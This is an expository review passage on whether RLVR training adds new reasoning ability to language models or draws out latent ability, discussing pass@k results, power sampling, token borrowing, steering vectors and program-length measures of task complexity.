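Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle with help from a teacher model. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and recorded which attempt was the first correct one. They then chose ten problems that took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that the model did not solve in 256 but seemed close to solving. The teacher wrote solutions to these twenty, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them before running GRPO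 on a wider range of problems. They repeated this cycle three times.

Across five models and three tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500), pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved in 256 attempts, and training made 226 of these solvable. The total unsolved fell to 350, so about 38 problems that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses.

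The starting scores are a reason for caution, though. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 20.3% on MATH-500 with a single attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of that model. With 256 attempts, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 and 12.2% of AIME 2025, while Zhang and colleagues' base version solved 68.3% of four years of AIME problems. The prompt, a length limit or something else in Cai and colleagues' set-up may have lowered the model's scores. If so, the model could already produce some of the "new" solutions. The counts also conflict in places. The published scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply about 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the paper lists 86.

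If the gain is real, it could come from latent ability or from something the teacher taught. Twenty solutions per round cannot contain the answers to hundreds of test problems, which suggests that much of the ability was latent. But a teacher can pass on a general method in very few examples, and the comparison with ordinary RLVR changes both the teaching and the choice of training problems, so it cannot isolate the effect of the teaching.

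*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Suppose a model solves a training problem once in eight attempts. If its true success rate is 1/8, its pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model happened to sample, and rarer solutions to other problems may disappear.

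The argument is slightly too strong, because one success in eight attempts does not show that the true success rate is near 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in eight attempts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The argument still holds for most problems with an observed success.

Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training weight went to problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

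Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, while a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. A model with a constant 0.2% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. In two separate tests, the problem would therefore go from "unsolvable" to "solvable" about 24% of the time without any training.

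A second experiment is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Updating only on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the success rate. GRPO would not update the model after eight failures, but Chen and colleagues describe a reward of −1 for a wrong answer, which can still make the sampled mistakes less likely. This presumably leaves more probability for other approaches, including ones the base model rarely uses. The training gave no worked solutions, so the result is at least as consistent with the base model already having the ability as with training having taught it.

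Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then drew 64 answers to each problem from the base model.

| Attempts by the base model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

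The base model could solve all 29 problems. It solved them in nearly a quarter of single attempts on average, so most were not rare successes. This is good evidence that training made the model more reliable on easy word problems, but it doesn't show what happens on problems that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts.

Du and colleagues also found that longer training can improve more than the formatting of answers. Short training of a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, mostly taught it to put its answer where the grader checked. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The percentages fit a test of 120 problems, which would make this a gain of 13 problems. The model improved at mathematics, but its higher single-attempt score could still come from problems it already solved occasionally.

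### Sampling from a sharper distribution

If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more likely, a better way of sampling might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing answers from the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z.

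With α = 4, the value used in the experiments, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no correct answers, judge or second model. It depends on the model's most probable answers being right more often.

Lowering the temperature, a standard setting in language models, looks like the same thing but isn't. A temperature of 1/α raises the probability of each next token to the power α and rescales at every step, without considering what could follow. Suppose there are only three possible answers, each two tokens long:

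| Answer | Base model | Low temperature, token by token | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| ba | 30% | 42% | 19% |
| bb | 30% | 42% | 19% |

The most likely answer is *ab*, but the first token is *b* 60% of the time because two answers begin with it. Low temperature raises that percentage, which makes *ab* less likely. The power distribution is based on the probabilities of complete answers, so it favours *ab*. In mathematics, *b* could be an opening that leads to many mediocre solutions, while *a* leads to a single solution to which the model assigns a fairly high probability.

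*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* gives the exact size of the difference. The odds of choosing *a* over *b* are greater under the power distribution by a factor of

exp((α − 1)(H_b − H_a)),

where H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of the text that can follow each token, a measure of how widely the model's probability is spread. Here only one continuation follows *a*, so H_a is 0, and two equally likely ones follow *b*, so H_b is ln 2. The factor is 2³ = 8. A rule that looks only at the next token's probabilities cannot know these entropies, so it cannot reproduce the power distribution in general.

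Nobody can compute Z for real answers, because it is a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program compares the two versions and keeps one of them.
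4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block and the process repeats.

The program accepts a new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)]),

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Z would appear in both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it cancels. If the model did its rewriting at normal temperature, q would equal p for the rewritten part and the fraction would be (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1). With α = 4, the program would then always accept a more probable version, and would accept one half as probable one time in eight. With enough rewrites, the results follow the power distribution.

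### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO training on MATH. Each score is for a single final answer.

| Model | Test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
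| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning for both Qwen models. It outperformed reinforcement learning on the HumanEval programming problems, which were unlike the training data. It also kept the variety across attempts that GRPO loses. With many attempts per problem, it solved about as many MATH-500 problems as ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

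However, much of the improvement comes from the lower temperature, which accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. The Phi comparison is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO lowered that model's programming score.

Power sampling also made the model generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as it would for an ordinary answer. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* includes an alternative that takes less compute, which is to sample four answers at low temperature and keep the one with the highest average probability per token. On MATH-500, this gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B an accuracy of 75.6%, compared with an average of 71.4% for a single answer from power sampling.

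The same paper proves that as α increases, accuracy on a problem changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and its log-probability. Power sampling therefore raises accuracy if right answers tend to be the more probable ones, but it makes confident mistakes more frequent. For example, if the model has only two possible answers and gives the wrong one 60% of the time, α = 4 lowers the chance of the right one from 40% to 16%.

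The paper also used power sampling to write solutions to 500 training problems and fine-tuned the model on them without checking the answers. At low temperature, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 68.3% for the original. Since the training used neither a teacher nor correct answers, the improvement must have come from the base model's own solutions.

### The tests of October 2026

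Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on newer models and harder problems, and compared it with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Test | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
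| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than ordinary sampling, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR. These gains look much smaller than Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. With eight attempts at each problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. It solved only two problems with power sampling that it did not solve with ordinary sampling.

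On AIME, power sampling gave no meaningful gain over greedy decoding for either model. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth about three points, and the greedy score comes from a single run. But a gain as large as RLVR's should still have been visible. The share of AIME answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may well favour repetition.

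Zhang and colleagues' settings may have put the method at a disadvantage. They kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. If the blocks are equal in length, each has 512 tokens instead of 192, so the sampler had fewer chances to revise each part of the answer. Better sampling might help more on AIME, but it would take more compute.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers do not get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. As α grows, Karan and Du's algorithm accepts almost no rewrites except those that make the text more probable. Power-SMC, a faster method that develops many answers in parallel, ends up with answers that share only a few different beginnings.

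Talwar and colleagues then tried a much simpler procedure. The model writes 16 answers in parallel, and every 64 tokens the program keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with this procedure, compared with 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with Power-SMC. The two methods tied on the instruction-tuned version and differed by one point on Phi-3.5-mini. The simple procedure did worse on GPQA, but picking the answer with the highest average probability matched or beat Power-SMC there. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping probable text rather than from sampling the power distribution accurately.

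To test the distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. The results varied widely:

- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH-500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA.
- Phi-3.5-mini gained 1.9 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GPQA.
- The base model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were too short to be useful.

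The collapse follows from the definition. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1. A ten-token guess with a probability of 60% per token is 2.6 times as probable as a careful 300-token solution with 98% per token. With α = 4, that ratio rises to about 45. The approximate samplers avoid this problem because they never get close enough to their target.

Training with milder sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's pass@k on MATH-500 at large k, while higher values of α lowered it. A little sharpening can therefore bring out solutions that ordinary sampling rarely finds.

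Faster samplers make the method more practical but don't remove these limits. For example, *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that concentrating the rewriting where the model is uncertain makes sampling up to 12.6 times faster with similar accuracy.

### What a rare success is worth

Repeated sampling can prove that a base model is able to solve a problem. If a sampled solution is correct and its reasoning is sound, the model produced it without help from an add-on, a teacher or further training. Failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a model with a success rate of about 1% could still fail 256 times in a row, and a poor prompt may also cause failures. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, which makes the scores with many samples more impressive but means the single-attempt scores understate what the models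 can do.

Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 10% of AIME problems in one attempt and 62% in 256 attempts. An add-on could therefore raise its single-attempt score to 20% without adding any mathematical ability, just by making the base model's correct solutions more frequent.

A correct solution that appears once in 256 attempts is of little use to a user, though, unless there is a way to identify it. Majority voting won't find it, because at least one wrong answer will usually be more common. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 30% of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts per problem, but its most common answer was right for only 16.7%. The RLVR-trained model did slightly better with a single attempt, at 19.3%.

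When correct answers are very rare, a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers helps little, because most of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Programming tests and computer-checked proofs are the main exceptions. They reject nearly all wrong answers, so even a very rare correct answer is usable.

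## Measurements of how little must be added to a base model

Reinforcement learning makes a base model's occasional successes more frequent. Several research groups have looked for the smallest addition that gives a base model scores similar to the trained model's, such as a few tokens, a direction in its activations or a short program. When a tiny addition is enough, they usually conclude that the base model already had the ability. That conclusion follows only if the addition is too small to have supplied the solutions. Some of these experiments keep the trained model running throughout, so the addition is much larger than it looks.

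### Borrowing tokens from a trained model

Zhang and colleagues, who found no meaningful gain from power sampling on AIME, also let Qwen3-4B-Base use some tokens from a version of itself that they had trained with GRPO. At each step, both models read the same text, and a program compares their most probable next tokens. The program uses the trained model's token when the two differ and otherwise samples from the base model as usual.

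The table gives results on 120 AIME problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| What produces the answer | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.44% | 43.33% |
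| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The borrowed tokens made up about 4% of the text and recovered 90.5% of the single-attempt gain from training. On MATH-500, the same rule recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of Qwen and Llama models.

Much of this follows from the rule itself. If the program always took the most probable token where the models agree, instead of drawing one at random, every token would be the trained model's first choice. The answer would then be the one that the trained model writes by itself under greedy decoding. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, ran almost exactly this version and report that it matched the trained model's accuracy on all four pairs they tested. Because the rule nearly guaranteed that match, the more informative finding is how rarely the two models disagree.

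A 4% share still amounts to about 250 borrowed tokens per answer, because answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens. The base model's own answers averaged 3,248 tokens, so borrowing also nearly doubled the average length.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, ran the exchange in both directions with Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions of it. One version, SimpleRL, came from GRPO. The other came from DAPO, a method that allows larger changes. The program switched models wherever their probabilities for the next token differed by more than a set amount. These are the results on AIME 2024:

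| Trained version | Exchange | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained model's tokens put into base model's answers | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model's tokens put into trained model's answers | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained model's tokens put into base model's answers | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
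| DAPO | Base model's tokens put into trained model's answers | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

The end points are again close to what the rule guarantees, since the program switches models at nearly every point where the choice matters. Meng and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which they capped the number of exchanges and let the original model finish the answer alone. Accuracy rose gradually as they raised the cap, and even the first few borrowed tokens helped. The base model can therefore benefit from a little early help, but no single token produces the whole gain.

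They also found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions, changed the model's probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did. The sparsity is therefore a feature of reinforcement learning, and an add-on that imitates another model's reasoning may have to intervene much more often.

### How much a few tokens can carry

The base model usually ranks the borrowed tokens highly already. In the four pairs of base and trained models that Akgül and colleagues studied, the top-ranked tokens differed at 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the trained model's choice ranked second on average in the base model's list and was nearly always in the top five. They conclude that reinforcement learning selects among paths the base model already contains.

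But a solution made up entirely of plausible tokens can still be one the base model would almost never write. If the base model gives each of 38 borrowed tokens a probability of 20%, its chance of producing all 38 unaided is less than one in 10^26. Its chance of reaching a correct answer is far higher, because many different texts lead to one. Repeated sampling, unlike the ranks of individual tokens, measures that chance directly.

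A small share of borrowed tokens is no evidence that the trained model contributed little, because those tokens can also carry a lot of information. Choosing one of five candidates at 250 points conveys up to 580 bits, while an AIME answer takes only about ten. In principle, the trained model could solve the problem and pass the base model the whole answer through its word choices. There is no sign that it does so deliberately, and most of the changes look mundane. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.2% were numbers.

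In at least one experiment, the added tokens do seem to have brought in ability from outside the base model. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) paired a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The larger model wrote a token wherever its probabilities differed sharply from the smaller one's. Scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

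| Model | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B base model | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| With about 4% of tokens from the 8B model | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| With about 13% of tokens from the 8B model | 52.4% | 80.0% |
| With 25% of tokens from the 8B model, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| 0.6B model after its own reasoning training | 43.4% | 64.1% |
| 8B reasoning model alone | 78.1% | 87.3% |

With 13% of its tokens supplied by the 8B model, the small model scored 32.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.2% for the version of it trained to reason. Training may not bring out everything a model can do, but the more natural explanation for a gap this large is that the 8B model did some of the mathematics.

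Shen and colleagues attribute the gain to the choice of positions rather than to the use of a strong model's tokens, because 4% of tokens at chosen positions helped more than 25% at random ones. The comparison shows that position matters, but inserting tokens at random positions also doubled the base model's accuracy, so the tokens' source matters too. The paper's main recovery rates use pass@8. By that measure, borrowing 4% of tokens recovered 91% of the gap to the trained small model, but only 53% by single-attempt accuracy.

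### The opening word and the later choices

In Zhang and colleagues' study, all 1,920 answers with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Starting the base model's answers with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain from training.

The effect can be larger on easier problems. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that opening with "Okay" raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, and that "Alright" raised Qwen3-14B's from 72% to 87%. Each model's opening word is the same for every problem, so it cannot supply solutions, and the gains must come from the base models' own ability. This is some of the clearest evidence that a base model can score far below its ability under ordinary prompting.

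The word itself is arbitrary, since opening with "Chicken" also brought out reasoning when the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in the mid-training data. The base model had learned to associate a particular opening with the text that usually follows it. A model pretrained without such examples might gain nothing from the cue, so the result is weak evidence of what pretraining on ordinary text alone provides.

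On AIME, the opening explains less than half of the gain. With the same first word, the later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). Zhang and colleagues tested whether this extra gain came merely from no longer choosing tokens at random where the two models disagreed. They still used the trained model to find the disagreements but inserted the base model's own top token at each one. This added only 1.5 points to the opening's effect, so the trained model's particular choices matter.

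Simple rules could not reproduce those choices. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Forcing "Wait" into the base model's answers at points where the models often disagreed lowered accuracy to 4.48%. Inserting it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens gave 6.25% accuracy, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

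Predicting where to intervene is much easier than predicting which token to use there. A small classifier that used only the base model's probabilities and the position in the text ranked a point where the models differed strongly above an ordinary point about 97% of the time. An add-on could therefore learn when to intervene fairly easily, but it would still need a way to choose the tokens.

Borrowing also avoided some of the loss of variety that comes with training. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. A control that took 92% of its complete answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model solved 61.5%, so combining the models within an answer worked better than using one model for each answer. But with this many attempts, the base model alone does as well as the trained one. The 95% interval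 for the mixture's advantage over the base model runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points, so the experiment does not establish that the mixture solves problems that the base model cannot.

### Steering the base model's activations

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, added to the activations to encourage some behaviour. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built one for backtracking by averaging a model's activations where it abandoned an approach and subtracting the overall average. The model backtracked more when the vector was added and less when it was subtracted. But the models they tested had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

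The same group then asked whether vectors could produce such reasoning in a base model, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2026). Their method has three stages:

1. A small network sorts the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, according to the model's activations.
2. For each kind, the researchers train a vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the trained model's next token where the two models disagree.
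3. During generation, both models read the text. Where they disagree about the next token, the trained model's activations determine which vector to add, and the base model then writes the token.

The base model therefore writes the entire answer. The trained model determines when to steer it and toward what kind of step, and a second small network sets how strongly.

For models trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered an average of about 76% of the gap across four model pairs and three mathematics tests, while steering 5% to 12% of tokens. It did far worse for models trained on another model's solutions. The contrast is clearest in the MATH-500 scores of three models trained from Qwen2.5-32B.

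| Trained model | Training | Base alone | Base with steering | Trained model alone | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas imitation teaches it new steps. They acknowledge that the low scores with imitation could also be due to their method failing to find good vectors.

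The paper's 11% average for models trained by imitation matches its individual results only if QwQ is included. The four models trained purely by imitation average about 8.5%. The 76% average for reinforcement learning depends partly on small models and easy problems. On the two sets drawn from MATH, the 7B and 32B pairs recovered 49% to 60%.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, applied so rarely, could not carry enough information to determine the answers. But 100 choices among 15 vectors can convey about 390 bits, far more than most answers need. A better argument is that each vector makes a broad kind of step more likely, so the vectors are poorly suited to conveying a particular number.

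The control experiments show how much the results depend on the trained model's choice of when to add a vector and which kind to add. For two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing the kind of vector at random reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and adding vectors at random positions gave −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. The base model can evidently carry out many of the steps, but it needs a trained model of its own size to determine when to do so.

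### One vector and no second model

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, left all the base model's weights unchanged and used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, which the program adds at one layer for every token of every problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector has 3,584 numbers, about 7 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

The model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics tests without the vector. The best single vector raised this to 40.1%, and full training reached 43.8%. Because the vector is the same for every problem, it cannot contain solutions to the test problems. Its training used checked answers but no other model's reasoning, so the gain is strong evidence of latent capability.

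Part of that gain comes from making the output less random. The untrained model scores 24.8% when it always takes its most probable token. Measured from that baseline, the best vector recovers about 80% of the gain from full training, rather than 87%. Vectors at different layers work differently. One at the last layer scored 29.4% and mostly made answers begin with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's improvement. The much higher scores from earlier layers must come from more than a change in the opening word.

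The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through post-training. It scored 21.5% with greedy decoding, 24.7% with the best single vector, and only 26.4% with full training.

Finding a relevant direction inside a base model is weaker evidence than improving its answers. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, ran the solutions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B through its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They made a steering vector by averaging the base model's activations shortly before each point where the solution backtracked. Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it produce many more words such as "Wait", but neither this vector nor one taken from the reasoning model had that effect on the base model.

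The base model therefore represented something relevant to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. Training seems to have connected this existing signal to a new behaviour. If so, the base model had only part of the ability before training.

This result can be reconciled with that of Venhoff and colleagues. They tested the same pair of models, whose reasoning version learned by imitation, and their steering recovered almost none of the gap (between −5.5% and 1.2%). Their steering succeeded with pairs whose reasoning version was trained by reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues studied only this one pair, though, and a vector trained for the purpose might have worked where an average of activations did not.

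### The shortest program that reaches a score

Tokens, vectors and training examples are hard to compare because they come in different units. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model with weights θ, the complexity of task T at score δ is

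C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }.

The length includes everything the program adds to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or extra weights, but not the model itself or standard software libraries. The measure resembles Donoway and colleagues' count of the bits a model absorbs in training, but it also covers methods without training.

Nobody can compute the true minimum length, since there may always be a shorter program that nobody has found. The researchers instead build many programs and keep the shortest for each score, which gives an upper limit on the minimum. The shortest of these programs contain a compressed prompt. Longer ones contain compressed examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, and the longest contain new weights.

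Three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with a minimal prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The program amounts to 3.3 bits for each of the 1,319 test problems, too few to specify the answers even if the program did nothing else. The model must therefore have supplied nearly all of the mathematics. A similarly short program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4 for English-to-French translation.

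These results are relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. As evidence, they turned a base model into a strong instruction-follower with 1,000 examples. Critics replied that scores on many tasks keep improving with much more training.

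Measuring program length reconciles the two observations. Getting Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K takes a program of about half a kilobyte, while getting it to 78.4% takes about 151 kilobytes, and much longer programs barely improve on that. So the hypothesis can hold for a moderate score and fail for a high one. As with guides, much of the first gain probably comes from showing the model what an answer should look like.

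Post-training greatly shortens the programs. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best measured GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the score. For the base version of the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, scores kept rising until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. A program that long could hold a complete new set of weights, so it is not a small addition that draws out existing abilities.

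Post-training also raised the best score SmolLM3 could reach on GSM8K, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Either post-training added some ability, or the base model already had more ability than any of the tested programs could bring out. An upper limit on program length cannot show which is true. The post-training data for both models included GSM8K's training problems, which probably explains part of the improvement.

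### What a small add-on would have to supply

Program length also gives a fairer measure of how much borrowed tokens add to a base model. Zhang and colleagues' method borrows 4% of its tokens from a trained model, but it runs that model at every step, so a program that uses the method has to contain the trained model, or at least its difference from the base model. The same is true of steering methods that rely on a trained model to determine when to steer.

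The difference between a base model and its trained version can be fairly small. Akgül and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights on only 100 problems to copy the trained models' probabilities. With these weights added, the base models matched the trained models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500. The added weights equaled 0.27% to 0.49% of the base models' parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the lower figure is about 19 million weights, or 38 megabytes, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of a single steering vector.

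The same paper gives better evidence that the base model can supply the right choices itself. Its training method, ReasonMaxxer, collects a few hundred of the base model's attempts at tens of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. At tokens where the model was uncertain, the method raises the probability of choices from correct attempts and lowers the probability of choices from wrong ones. On six mathematics tests, the resulting models matched or exceeded models trained with full reinforcement learning. The only outside information was which attempts were correct. The method changes the base model's weights, but the same attempts could in principle be used to train an add-on.

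These token-borrowing experiments don't show whether a small add-on could learn those choices, because the model supplying the tokens was always at least as large as the one receiving them. Nudging takes its tokens from a smaller model, but a good prompt alone achieved much of its gain on GSM8K. A direct test would let a small trained model choose the tokens wherever a large base model is uncertain, and compare the results with those from a trained model as large as the base model. The small model could easily supply "Alright", but the later choices, which account for more than half of the gain on AIME, depend on the problem and everything written so far.
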